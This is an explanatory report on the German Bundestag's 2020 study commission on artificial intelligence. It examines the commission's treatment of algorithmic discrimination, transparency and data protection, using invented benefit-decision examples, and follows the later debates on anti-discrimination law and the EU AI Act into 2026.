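# Discrimination, transparency and sustainability in the German Bundestag's 2020 report on artificial intelligence

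## The commission, its report and the place of the three themes

From 2018 to 2020, a study commission of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, examined artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on society, the economy and the environment. Most of its final report, which runs to about 800 pages, covers individual fields such as health or mobility, but some concerns come up in nearly every field. AI systems may disadvantage people because of their sex or origin. Those affected often cannot find out how a system reached its result or what it did with their data, and the computing uses a good deal of electricity. Discrimination and ecological sustainability have their own chapters in the general report, the part on overarching topics, while the members dealt with transparency under risk, law, ethics and society.

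### What a study commission can do

A study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) is a temporary body of members of parliament and outside experts. Rule 56 of the Bundestag's rules of procedure lets the Bundestag set one up to prepare decisions on broad and important subjects, and a Bundestag brochure describes giving advice as central to a commission's work. The commission ends its work with a report and recommendations, which the Bundestag then debates. The commission itself cannot pass laws or give orders to ministries.

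The motion that created the AI commission required it to identify where the state needed to act, in Germany, in Europe and internationally, and to make concrete proposals to political decision-makers. In spring 2020 the Greens, then in opposition, pointed out that, as far as they knew, no government had taken up the recommendations of an earlier study commission on the internet and digital society. They asked the government 25 questions about the AI commission's interim findings, including whether it would ensure that AI systems used by the state do not discriminate. The government gave a single answer to all 25 in its reply, the Bundesregierung's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020). It said that it does not act on provisional reports or assess them in public, but promised that the findings of all relevant bodies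 would feed into the update of its own AI strategy, which it had adopted in November 2018, about two months after the commission first met.

### From the motion to the report

Official documents give different dates for when the Bundestag set up the commission. The English executive summary by the Bundestag (2020) gives 26 June 2018, while the government's reply gives 28 June. The 28th is correct. The minutes of that day's sitting, the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 19/42* (2018), contain the debate on the motion. In a press release of the same day, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018), the Social Democrats (SPD) announced that the Bundestag had set up the commission "today". The 26th is probably the date on the motion itself, number 19/2978. The paper with the next number, the Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission „Berufliche Bildung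 in der digitalen Arbeitswelt“* (2018), is a motion by the same four parliamentary groups for a commission on vocational training, and it is dated 26 June.

Those four groups were the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), the SPD, the liberal FDP and the Left. The Greens also supported the motion, but Anna Christmann objected that the commission would meet behind closed doors. Martin Hebner of the right-wing AfD asked what a commission reporting in 2020 could still settle when companies were already using the technology. Nadine Schön (CDU/CSU) answered that politicians set the conditions under which firms use new technology and do not design the work of individual firms. Hebner's concern about timing was reasonable, but the same objection applies to almost any slow and careful inquiry into a fast-moving field.

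Daniela Kolbe, the SPD member who later chaired the commission, spoke in the same debate. According to the Bundestag's record, she said she liked study commissions because they work from scientific evidence, across party lines and towards a consensus, which she often missed in current politics. She also raised discrimination, before the commission had first met. She argued that there could be less discrimination in future if lawmakers regulated algorithms properly from the start. As a warning, she cited Pennsylvania, where software estimates for judges how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. She said skin colour weighs heavily in the result.

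The commission had 19 members of the Bundestag and 19 experts. The Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, attended its first meeting on 27 September 2018, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018). The members divided the fields in which AI is used among six project groups. The groups on business, government and health met from February to September 2019, and were followed by one on work, education and research, one on mobility and one on the media. The members then picked out the topics from the groups' findings that cut across all fields, and these became the general report.

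The commission went some way to meet Christmann's complaint about closed doors. It put the experts' presentations online, published summaries after each project phase, opened a digital platform for citizens in the spring of 2020 and streamed the presentation of its findings that September. Because of the pandemic, it moved its meetings to video and cancelled planned focus groups and a trip to Russia and Finland. On 28 October 2020 Kolbe, as chair, handed the final report to Schäuble, as shown in a photograph in the Bundestag's *Übergabe von Berichten* (2020). The report appeared that day as printed paper 19/23700.

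By then the commission and its project groups had met 94 times but had not fully reached the consensus that Kolbe had hoped for. Schröder and Röspel (2020), two members who compiled a reader of verbatim passages for trade unionists, counted 71 dissenting opinions, which are statements printed in the report by members who reject part of it, and six replies to them. The number of dissents is a poor measure of disagreement among the commission's 38 members, because a member can dissent from a single chapter and accept the rest, and some dissents have far more support than others. Fourteen people signed the CDU/CSU's dissent on data and law, while three signed the Left's on business and work. Anyone who quotes a recommendation as the commission's view has to check whether a dissent goes with it.

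### Where the themes sit

The general report opens with a chapter on the term "artificial intelligence" and ends with chapters on research and on the pandemic. The three themes appear in the seven chapters in between.

| Chapter | Subject | Bearing on the themes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Data | access to data, their quality and their protection |
| 3 | Discrimination | how to detect and prevent it |
| 4 | Risk | which systems need stricter duties, including transparency |
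| 5 | Law | data protection, liability, use of AI by authorities |
| 6 | Ethics | principles, among them transparency and freedom from discrimination |
| 7 | Society | what people should know about the systems that affect them |
| 8 | Ecology | energy and resource use, environmental benefits |

The general report has ten chapters in about seventy pages. It starts around page 48, and by page 119 the business group's report has begun. Much of the detail, and a good part of what the commission wanted done, is in other parts of the document. The project group on government, for instance, wrote the demand that AI systems used by the state must not discriminate, and the business group proposed a "Sustainable AI" brand.

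### Human-centred AI

Human-centred AI was meant to be the idea that connected the parts of the report. The executive summary describes it as AI that puts human well-being and dignity first, benefits society, and preserves or even strengthens people's control over how they live and their freedom to decide. The summary also argues that people will trust AI if they see that it respects these limits, and that trust will lead to acceptance and then to commercial success for "AI made in Europe". It states this as a conviction and cites no evidence. The argument still matters because it allowed members who cared most about rights and members who cared most about industry to endorse the same statement, though it includes no rule for cases where protecting a right costs money.

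The members also described AI as "a powerful tool, but ultimately just a tool". Racism and unequal chances in education existed before AI, and parliament and government have to find political answers to them. AI can make such problems more visible, make them worse or help carry out a solution. In the ethics chapter, however, the commission holds that the values of developers, and above all of those who train learning systems, are always "inscribed" in technology, a passage that Schröder and Röspel reprint. The two statements are consistent if "just a tool" means that only humans bear responsibility, which is also the commission's position in that chapter, but they contradict each other if it means that the technology is neutral.

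### Learning systems, bias and discrimination

The commission deliberately left AI undefined and focused mostly on learning systems, in which people set up only a starting configuration and the software then learns from data how to solve its task. It also kept to systems already in use or likely to come into use within a few years, reasoning that no existing system came anywhere near human abilities and that none was likely to in the short or medium term. AI has since advanced much faster than the members expected in 2020. The limit did fairly little harm to the treatment of the three themes, because software that sorts job applications or benefit claims already fell within it.

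A face-recognition system at an office door shows how learning from data can go wrong. Developers show the software many labelled pictures and adjust its settings until it makes few mistakes on them, rather than writing rules about noses and eyes. What it learns depends on who is in the pictures. In a talk at a German data protection foundation, Youn (2021), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Diskriminierung*, described a set of faces collected by the US government for training AI, in which 75 per cent of the people were men and 80 per cent were light-skinned. If skin tone is spread evenly across the sexes, a thousand such pictures include 600 of light-skinned men and only 50 of darker-skinned women. A system that failed on all 50 could still be right 95 per cent of the time, so training does little to correct this, and a developer who looks only at the overall score will not see the problem.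 Youn adds that developers often share a similar background and, mostly unintentionally, reproduce their own view of the world in the data they choose, which makes them less likely to notice the problem.

The system's higher error rate for one group is a bias, a systematic distortion in its results. Discrimination is an unjustified disadvantage tied to a protected characteristic such as sex, ethnic origin or disability. Bias is a nuisance when the software sorts holiday photographs, but if the same software keeps locking darker-skinned women out of their workplace and the employer has no good reason for tolerating it, it is hard not to call this discrimination. The terms are easy to confuse, and *Bias und Halluzinationen von KI-Systemen* (2025), a paper by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), lists human bias, bias in AI systems and algorithmic discrimination separately.

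More balanced data would help in the office door example, but not necessarily in Kolbe's example from Pennsylvania. A system trained on arrest records can reproduce a difference by skin colour without receiving skin colour as an input, if the police have arrested members of one group more readily than others for the same conduct. Even complete and correct arrest records can then mislead about who is dangerous.

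### What 84 ethics documents have in common

Chapter 6 of the general report cites a study that counted how many of 84 documents on AI ethics mentioned each of 11 principles. Transparency came first with 73, followed by justice and fairness with 68. Responsibility and avoiding harm each appeared in 60 documents, and data protection in 47. Sustainability appeared in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in six.

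The count is good evidence of the vocabulary used in AI principles. By 2020 almost all of them used the word transparency or a related term, while five documents in six left out the environment. But the categories are too wide for the count to be good evidence of agreement. The justice and fairness category includes non-discrimination, but also diversity, access and legal remedies, so a document that only asks for wider access to AI counts the same as one that demands protection from biased decisions. The count also doesn't measure whether organisations kept to the principles they mentioned.

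The ranking does not measure importance. Dignity is second from the bottom, yet the commission judged all AI policy by human dignity as protected by the German constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The members' own priorities also differed from the ranking. They singled out eight principles as especially important, including transparency, justice and freedom from discrimination, but not data protection or sustainability. Both still have a firm place in the general report. Ecology is there because it was part of the commission's mandate. The commission's full title included "ecological potential", and in the founding debate Christmann welcomed the fact that the members would look at ecological risks as well as opportunities.

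### First reactions

The earliest responses came from people who had helped to write the report. René Röspel, who had led the SPD's side in the commission, spoke for the parliamentary group on the day of publication. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), he insisted that the added value of AI must be social and listed four recommendations that the group had secured: more research on the labour market, a debate on the future of social security, stronger co-determination (the employees' say in company decisions) and more research on how people and machines work together. None of the four concerns discrimination, transparency or the environment.

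Lothar Schröder, the trade unionist among the experts, assessed the report in more detail in the reader that he and Röspel published a few weeks later. In his judgement, the report met 15 of 21 demands made by the services union ver.di, partly met four and failed to meet two. He considered the demand for transparent and demonstrably controlled AI met, the demand for a special data protection law for employees only partly met, and the demand for whistleblower protection unmet.

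Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom (2020), praised the report as a "mammoth" work of lasting use for reference. Bitkom had a tie to the commission, since Susanne Dehmel, a member of its management, had sat on it as an expert. Bitkom's president, Achim Berg, wanted the principle of collecting as little data as possible to give way to the availability of data and to people's and firms' control over them, because he considered data too valuable to leave unused. That went further than the commission, which wanted to clarify how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to AI but leave its basic principles alone. Berg also rejected any separate regulation of AI. He argued that laws should deal with the effects of a technology and that, where AI enters high-risk areas, lawmakers should build on each sector's existing rules and authorities. This was close to the commission's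 recommendations, which gave supervision mainly to the existing authorities of each sector.

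## Finding and preventing discrimination by AI systems

Although Chapter 3 of the general report covers discrimination, the project group on government gives the most practical instructions. The group held that the state, because of its sovereign tasks, must take particular care when it uses AI systems that affect people's chances of taking part in society. A person who needs housing benefit has only one office to apply to, whereas someone who distrusts a bank's software can try another bank. The group demands that the state's AI systems not discriminate when in use. In the wording that Schröder and Röspel reprint, the "system" in use may mean the AI system together with the official who decides.

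### From the tender to the review

The group wanted authorities to follow a standard process for buying, introducing and running AI systems. Before buying a system, an authority defines its purpose, its quality goals and its fairness measures, which compare numerically how it treats different groups. For housing benefit, the purpose might be to separate simple applications from those that need a closer look. The quality goal might be that the system wrongly marks at most five per cent of eligible people for rejection, and the fairness measure might check that this rate is about the same for women and men. An authority that skips this step gets whatever the vendor optimised for and has no standard to judge the system by afterwards. Outsiders can check this step fairly easily by looking for such figures in the tender documents.

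The group also wanted citizens', social and disability associations to join the debate early, especially when an authority sets the criteria and selects the data. It considered their involvement essential whenever a system could affect people's fundamental rights, though its recommendation gives them a say but no veto. The *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (2026), by the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, describes a problem such groups might notice. Software that preselects job applicants often treats an interrupted career as a defect, which systematically disadvantages people who have cared for children or relatives. An association of carers would spot this at once, but its advice is much less useful after the developers have built the criterion in.

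In its work on smart cities, the group gave high priority to checking data for consistency, integrity and possible distortions, and it wanted qualified trust centres or individuals to do the checking. Some distortions are easy to find by comparing the people in the data with the population, but others, such as those in the arrest records in Kolbe's example, are harder to find. In another example from the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, software trained on the records of a company that has mostly hired men will continue to prefer men, yet those records would pass a purely technical check. The checker has to judge whether the past decisions were fair, and cannot do so from statistics alone.

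Officials who use such systems for decisions that could cause more than trivial harm need training. The group wanted them to learn how machine learning works in general, that its results are statistical, and how to interpret them. An official who reads "80 per cent likely to be ineligible" should know that, even if the figure is accurate, about 20 in 100 people with similar data are eligible, and the applicant may be one of them. The group also wanted training and degree courses for future officials to cover AI.

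According to the Bundestag's executive summary, once the system is running, the authority first establishes whether it is used in a field where fundamental rights need protection and equal treatment is especially important, such as access to social benefits. If so, the authority must regularly examine both the machine's result and the final human decision for discrimination, though the summary doesn't specify how often. The process allows for failure, since its last steps include adapting the system, redesigning it or ending its use.

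Twelve members on the CDU/CSU's side dissented from the chapter of the executive summary that contains these reviews. The chapter also proposes a digital tax on platforms, and the same dissent covers the media group's recommendations on media markets, so the members were probably objecting more to the tax than to the reviews.

### Why the final decision needs its own review

Examining the software alone is not enough to find discrimination. Suppose 1,000 eligible people with German-sounding names and 1,000 with foreign-sounding names apply for a benefit. The software recommends approving or rejecting each application, and an official decides.

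| Invented figures | German-sounding names | Foreign-sounding names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Wrongly marked for rejection by the software | 50 | 100 | 2:1 |
| Errors that officials correct | 20 (40%) | 10 (10%) | |
| Wrongly rejected in the end | 30 | 90 | 3:1 |

The officials reduce wrongful rejections in both groups, from 150 to 120 in total. But the gap between the groups grows from 2:1 to 3:1, which an authority that checked only the total would miss, because officials catch four in ten errors in the first group and only one in ten in the second. Perhaps they find letters in imperfect German harder to follow, or doubt the software less when its result matches what they already suspect. The authority would need to review the final decisions to find the wider gap, and the software's own results to know whether to repair the software or retrain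 its staff.

Real authorities have a harder job because they don't know which applicants were wrongly rejected. To find out, they can draw a random sample of applications and have experienced officials decide them again without seeing the software's recommendation. This is better than counting successful appeals, since people who speak little German or fear the authorities may be less likely to appeal. The sample has to be fairly large. With 50 eligible applicants from each group, the reviewers would expect to find one or two wrongful rejections in the first group and four or five in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 500 from each, they would expect 15 and 45, a difference that is very hard to attribute to chance.

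The first gap, 50 against 100, existed before any official opened a file, and the developer could have found it. The first recommendation in chapter 3 of the general report applies to such cases. The commission noted that researchers had done a great deal of work on detecting and preventing discrimination in AI systems. It wanted the state to promote the transfer of this work into everyday software development, as quickly and broadly as possible and with researchers overseeing it. *Mögliche Diskriminierung durch algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme und maschinelles Lernen* (Kolleck and Orwat, 2020), a survey of the subject from the Bundestag's own technology assessment office, was ready in the month the commission reported.

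In practice, a developer might automatically compare error rates between groups each time it retrains the system, and hold back the new version if the gap exceeds a set limit. Programmers already handle other kinds of fault this way. The recommendation is sensible, but the executive summary gives no deadline, budget or responsible body for it, so it is hard to say when it would be fulfilled. A developer's tests also cannot predict what officials will do with the results.

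### Choosing between fairness measures

The process asks authorities to define fairness measures but does not prescribe any. That leaves a real choice, because reasonable measures can conflict.

In another invented case, 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people apply, of whom 800 older and 500 younger people are eligible. The software has the same error rates for both groups: it wrongly rejects ten per cent of eligible people and wrongly approves ten per cent of the others. It rejects 260 older people, 80 of them wrongly, and 500 younger people, 50 of them wrongly. About three in ten rejections of older people are therefore mistakes, compared with one in ten for younger people, even though the equal error rates look fair.

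The developer could try to make rejections equally reliable. If the software wrongly rejected only 20 of the 800 eligible older people and everything else stayed the same, one rejection in ten would be a mistake in both groups. But an eligible younger person would then be four times as likely to be wrongly rejected (10 per cent against 2.5). Better software reduces this conflict, but as long as the groups differ in their share of eligible people and the software wrongly rejects anyone, it cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable rejections.

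A third possible measure, equal approval rates, makes little sense for a benefit. The software in the first version approves 740 older and 500 younger people, and the authority could close that gap only by rejecting people who are legally entitled to the benefit or paying people who aren't. The same measure is much easier to defend for job interview invitations, especially if the employer suspects that its own criteria are skewed.

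A statistician can work out the drawbacks of each measure and whom it hurts. But politicians or accountable officials should decide, within the limits of the law, whether it is worse to refuse an eligible person or to pay an ineligible one, and how to spread the remaining mistakes, because these are political questions. This is the best argument for choosing the measure before buying a system, with the affected groups present. Otherwise a software company makes the choice, possibly without realizing it.

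### Sensitive data

All these measures require the reviewer to know who belongs to which group. This is usually simple for sex and age, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation unless one of its exceptions applies. A rule meant to protect minorities can therefore stop an authority from finding out that its software treats them badly. Guessing group membership from names, as in the first example, is crude and does not work at all for disability.

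As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act contains an exception, Article 10(5), that allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include software that assesses claims to essential public benefits or selects job applicants. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit reuse of the sensitive data, control access closely and keep the data from other parties. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first.

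The exception only partly meets the commission's recommendation. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An authority that buys a finished product is usually only a user, or "deployer", and the article as adopted does not mention deployers. In the benefit example, the provider could therefore measure the 2:1 gap in the software, but the authority, the only body able to see the 3:1 gap, would need another legal basis to measure it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk category. One way around the problem is to send the system pairs of made-up applications that differ only in the name, but this tests the software and reveals little about officials' everyday decisions.

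### What the General Equal Treatment Act covers

If the commission's preventive steps fail, a victim of discrimination would turn to the General Equal Treatment Act (AGG), Germany's main anti-discrimination statute. It covers discrimination based on ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual identity, mainly in employment and everyday private contracts. It does not protect citizens from discrimination by public authorities, the bodies that the commission's most detailed recommendations address. The constitution prohibits such discrimination, but as the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte points out, a victim who wants damages must sue for breach of official duty, bear the whole burden of proof and show that someone was at fault. The state of Berlin has closed this gap for its own authorities with a separate law.

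In the private sector, the AGG eases the burden of proof. A claimant has to prove only facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then show that there was none. This works fairly well when a job advertisement asks for "young" staff. But a person rejected by software sees only her own result. She may not know that software was involved, and she does not know how it treated others. In the invented example, none of the 90 wrongly rejected people could tell from their own file that their group fared three times as badly.

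Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how large the gap in the AGG is. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte probably goes too far in saying that victims currently have no way at all under the act to challenge algorithmic discrimination, since an employer that rejects women because they are women breaks the law whatever tool it uses. Bundestag printed paper 21/6669 makes the more careful claim that the act in its present form deals with the problem only inadequately. The paper relies on *Automatisch benachteiligt*, an expert opinion by the law professors Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh (2023), commissioned by the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency.

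The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte cites the same opinion and, like the agency, demands that makers, suppliers and users of such software be required to disclose how it works, and that those affected have an effective right to that information. This would help, but an explanation of the software is not in itself evidence of discrimination. A claimant also needs to know how other people fared, which the commission's regular reviews would show. If authorities and employers had to publish their error rates by group, she could present them as her first indication of discrimination. The organisation also wants recognised associations to be able to sue in their own right, because algorithmic discrimination often shows up only in statistics. A Bundestag motion includes the same demand and would extend the AGG to state action.

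The government's reform is much more modest. The ministries' draft of April 2026 would give victims four months instead of two to make a claim, set up an arbitration body at the agency and allow the agency to support claimants in court. Associations had four days to comment on the draft. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte wanted a deadline of three years, or at least twelve months. Two extra months are of little use to people who may learn from a newspaper years later that a system was biased.

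The agency's commissioner, Ferda Ataman, called the reform plans inadequate in June 2026, according to DW's *Germany sees record number of discrimination claims in 2025* (2026). The agency had received 13,067 requests for advice in 2025, 1,662 more than the year before. The figure covers all kinds of discrimination, so it is a poor measure of discrimination by software. A business news item, *Algorithmic Bias in Hiring Sparks German Law Overhaul Demands* (2026), reports that Ataman also demanded a legal right for applicants to know when an algorithm has rejected them. The item is weak evidence for her exact wording, but the demand fits the agency's earlier position. Such a right would remove the first obstacle, that victims do not know there is anything to challenge.

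According to von Stosch (2026), in *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz*, the Bundestag held its first reading that month and a committee hearing on 5 October. Von Stosch thinks the draft achieves its aims only in part. In November the draft still did not cover algorithmic discrimination, as Lorch and Streitbörger (2026) complained in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*. They describe a delivery service that locked a Black driver out of his work account because its face-recognition check did not recognise him, though he at least knew that a machine had failed. In March the Council of Europe had already given its member states non-binding guidelines for preventing discrimination throughout the life of an AI system, as its *Begründung zur Empfehlung CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026) explains.

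### The Left's motion on AI in the federal administration

On 17 March 2026, the Left's parliamentary group tabled the motion *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (Lemke, Bünger and colleagues 2026, printed paper 21/4758), the nearest thing to a parliamentary test of the commission's ideas. As a warning, the motion cites the Netherlands, where authorities unlawfully reclaimed social benefits from people whose names they did not identify as Dutch. It calls on the government to assess the risks of every AI application in the federal administration, publish the results in a register and modernise anti-discrimination law. Under the motion, the administration should not use any application that risks racist or sexist discrimination or discrimination against disabled people. To ensure this, it should know what data each application was trained on, examine every application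 for risks of discrimination and check the quality of the results before and during use.

Much of this follows the commission, but the commission wanted to find and stop discrimination, while the Left would exclude any system that carries a risk of it. By the motion's own reasoning, developers of language models can hardly rule out bias in their training data. Taken literally, the standard would therefore ban such models from the administration, yet elsewhere the motion accepts them for translation and transcription. An authority that buys a commercial language model also cannot realistically examine all its training data. In one respect, the motion requires less than the commission did, because its quality control covers the results of AI applications but not officials' final decisions. In the benefit example, it would find the 2:1 gap but miss the 3:1 gap.

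On 10 June 2026 the committee on digital affairs recommended that the Bundestag reject the motion. The CDU/CSU, the SPD and the AfD voted for rejection, the Greens and the Left voted against, and two other committees split the same way that day. The chairman, Hansjörg Durz (CDU/CSU), had sat on the study commission and was one of the twelve who signed the 2020 dissent. The parties' reasons are in printed paper 21/6406, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The CDU/CSU thanked the government for supporting the EU's plans to amend the AI Act, which the Left regards as a dangerous loosening of the rules. The AfD said the motion would slow down competition, innovation and efficiency. The SPD argued that a bill already before parliament met the motion's central aims and that events in Brussels had made the motion out of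 date. The Greens found the motion too focused on risks but considered the dangers real, and they wanted the state to set an example with transparent systems and clear risk assessments. Only the Greens mentioned discrimination in the recorded discussion, while the Left spoke more generally of risks to the environment and society.

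## Transparency, auditing and data protection

A review may show that an authority's software treats some people badly, but it comes too late for people who have already been rejected. They need to know that software was involved, what it relied on and how to object. The project group on government wanted authorities to decide in advance, for each system, how much of this they must tell the public.

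### From the risk class to the rejection letter

The wording that Schröder and Röspel reprint requires authorities to classify the risk of every system whose statistical model comes from machine learning, without exception. The risk class determines how much the authority must disclose and how much traceability (*Nachvollziehbarkeit*) is required, the commission's term for how well others can reconstruct a result. For a high-risk system, the authority should disclose the data behind it, the kind of input it takes, the quality of that input and the quality criteria.

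For housing benefit software, this might mean publishing that the developer trained it on applications from 2015 to 2019, that it reads income and rent from a scanned form and misreads a figure on three forms in 100, and that it is allowed to wrongly mark at most five per cent of eligible people for rejection. An advice centre could use these details to look for errors in a rejection. If local rents have risen sharply since 2019, the training data are out of date, and if the applicant filled in the form by hand, a misread figure may explain the rejection.

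The group was less clear about when the duty to disclose begins. One chapter requires disclosure for high-risk systems, while another requires it as soon as errors could cause more than trivial harm. An authority that wanted to disclose little would choose the first wording. For example, software that forwards letters to the right department is hardly high-risk, but it would meet the second threshold because a misdirected letter can delay a family's rent money by a month.

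According to the Bundestag's executive summary, Chapter 7 of the general report also requires that anyone affected by a decision based on an AI system receive enough information to exercise their rights and, potentially, question the decision. A simple test is whether a letter announcing such a decision contains anything the applicant could show to be wrong. An applicant told only "We processed your application with the help of AI" has nothing to dispute, but if the letter says "The system put your monthly income at 2,900 euros", she can send in a payslip for 2,400.

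### Labels, seals and audits

The commission recommended simple labels for chatbots, with explanations in plain language. Anyone can check for a label by opening the chat. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, so the recommendation has largely become law. The commission was vaguer about how systems reach decisions. It asked providers for transparency "appropriate to the interests" involved, which leaves companies plenty of room to withhold information by citing trade secrets.

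They also wanted Germany to push for a common EU strategy on AI risks, using tools such as certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments. An approval procedure can keep a system off the market, which makes it much stronger than a voluntary commitment, whose limits companies set themselves. The business group thought that a seal created by the German AI association in 2019 could build trust if more organisations backed it and its criteria became more concrete. It also suggested an international label like the energy labels on household appliances. This comparison is a little too hopeful, because an energy label mainly shows how much electricity an appliance uses, while a single grade for an AI system would hide the fact that it was accurate but also opaque and careless with personal data.

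The ethics chapter calls for rules that bring ethical questions into impact assessments, audits and certification. In a technical audit of the benefit software, the auditor measures error rates and checks the documentation. An ethical question would be whether applicants can still reach a human being, or whether the office should score people who have nowhere else to apply. Because such questions have no pass mark, outsiders will often disagree about whether the answers are good, though they can check whether an audit standard includes the questions and whether somebody answered them.

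The same chapter proposes ethical standards, modelled on Germany's corporate governance code, that companies and authorities could use to assess their own conduct. In the business group's vision for 2030, every company in the DAX and MDAX, the two main German share indices, has declared its compliance with such standards.

Traceability also matters when someone seeks compensation. The commission saw no urgent need for new liability rules for AI, but it wanted technical standards that would make it possible to trace, and so prove, what happened inside a system. Without such standards, the existing rules would help an injured person much less than they appear to.

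### Bound and discretionary decisions

Chapter 5.6 of the general report names three provisions on fully automatic decisions, in tax law, social law and general administrative law. The chapter concludes that an authority may issue such a decision only where a statute expressly allows it and the decision is bound, meaning that the law prescribes the outcome once certain conditions are met. Words such as "must" usually indicate such a rule.

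Granting housing benefit is a bound decision. If household size, rent and income meet the conditions, the office has to pay an amount set by a formula. Support for further training is discretionary. The employment agency "may" pay for a course, so an official weighs the applicant's prospects against the cost. Suppose a neural network estimates a 38 per cent chance that the course will lead to a job, the agency refuses everyone below 40, and the applicant sues. The constitution guarantees her a court review, but the court can review the use of discretion only if it knows the considerations behind the decision. The judge can't tell from the 38 per cent figure whether the network lowered her score because of an outdated qualification or because of the years she spent caring for a child.

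The commission therefore excluded learning systems from discretionary decisions as long as they remain black boxes. Classic expert systems, which apply rules written by people, can meet the requirement. The business group likewise wanted developers to check whether more transparent methods could do the same job, and it saw promise in hybrid systems that learn decision trees, which a person can follow step by step. This part of the report still applies, because language models can now write a persuasive justification for almost any result, and a court would still have to know whether the stated reasons produced that result.

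The commission's limit excludes learning systems from cases that call for judgement, where they would be most useful. Where the law permits full automation, the conditions are often so clear that an ordinary program can apply them. In one passage, the government group goes further and rules out learning components whenever an authority has to explain and justify a decision, even if it has no discretion. German authorities have to give reasons for most written decisions, so taken literally, this would leave learning systems with little more than a supporting role.

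### When officials follow the machine

In 2020 no statute governed the use of software that recommends a decision but leaves an official to make it. Under the German constitution, the state needs a statutory basis for acts that burden citizens. The commission argued that a recommendation can itself burden citizens if it narrows the official's freedom to decide. The more clearly research shows that officials typically follow the software, the stronger the case for a statute. The members considered it an open question how often officials contradict a recommendation and called for sociological and psychological studies.

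How officials respond to wrong recommendations is much more informative about whether they check the software's work than how often they agree with it overall. If the software is right in 95 cases out of 100, a careful official agrees with it about 95 times, and one who never opens a file agrees 100 times. In the earlier benefit example, officials corrected only 30 of the software's 150 wrongful rejections and followed the other 80 per cent. A real authority could measure this by adding deliberately wrong recommendations to a set of test files.

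In December 2023 the European Court of Justice reasoned similarly about credit scores, ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on it. Having a person nominally make the final decision is therefore not a safe way to avoid the rules on automation.

### The dispute over risk classes

The study commission argued over whether to sort AI systems in general into risk classes before anyone uses them. The idea came from the Data Ethics Commission, a separate expert body of the federal government, which presented 75 recommendations in October 2019. The Data Ethics Commission proposed five levels, based on how likely a system is to cause harm and how serious that harm would be.

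| Level | Potential for harm | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none or negligible | no special measures |
| 2 | some | transparency duties, published risk assessment, audits |
| 3 | regular or significant | approval before use |
| 4 | serious | constant monitoring by the supervisory authority |
| 5 | unacceptable | full or partial ban |

The Data Ethics Commission bases its case on proportionality, so the rules become stricter as the possible harm increases. Assigning systems to risk classes in advance also lets developers find out what requirements a product must meet before they spend money on it, and the rules can protect the public before anyone is harmed.

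Bitkom's *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht der DEK* (2020) welcomed the Data Ethics Commission's opinion as an important contribution but opposed general risk classes, warning of overregulation and bureaucracy. It used the example of a drinks machine, but the machine's software would presumably fall into level 1 and face no special duties, which weakens the example. A stronger objection is that if the scheme covers every algorithm, somebody still has to classify the drinks machine, and a small company may need a lawyer to confirm that nothing applies to it. Classes can also mislead, because the same image recognition software may sort holiday photographs in one place and identify suspects in another.

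The members could not agree, and the Bundestag's summary calls the proposal controversial. In their compromise, they wanted to limit requirements to high-risk applications and avoid treating all AI as suspect. Any duty of transparency or traceability would depend on how critical the system was in its particular use. This would spare the makers of harmless software from such duties, but someone would still have to assess systems to determine which uses are high-risk. The government group's rule for state systems requires such an assessment and is stricter than the compromise for the economy as a whole.

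The EU AI Act draws on both positions. It lists high-risk uses in advance, as the Data Ethics Commission would have wanted, but imposes its heaviest duties only for those uses. A provider may argue that a system in a listed field is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception does not apply if the system profiles people.

### Keeping the GDPR's balance

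The commission thought that the GDPR had struck a balance between data protection and innovation, and that lawmakers should keep it but clarify uncertain points, such as when a company may train a system on data it collected for another purpose. The members wanted to leave part of this to codes of conduct and certification, which the regulation already provides for. They recommended evaluating these voluntary commitments after five years and, if necessary, replacing them with laws. They did not specify who would do the evaluation or when the five years would start. Counted from the report, the five years ended in October 2025.

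Eight members of the Bundestag and six experts, among them Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom, signed the CDU/CSU's dissent on data and law. It covers the summary's chapter on data and all the legal recommendations in chapter 5.7, including those on the GDPR. These fourteen people, more than a third of the commission, therefore objected to at least part of its data protection policy. The CDU/CSU parliamentary group's position paper *Datenstrategie der Bundesregierung* (May 2020) suggests why. It describes data as an indispensable resource that people can reuse as often as they like, and it sees Germany in a "battle of systems" with rivals that include China. To a group with these views, merely preserving the GDPR's balance probably looked too timid.

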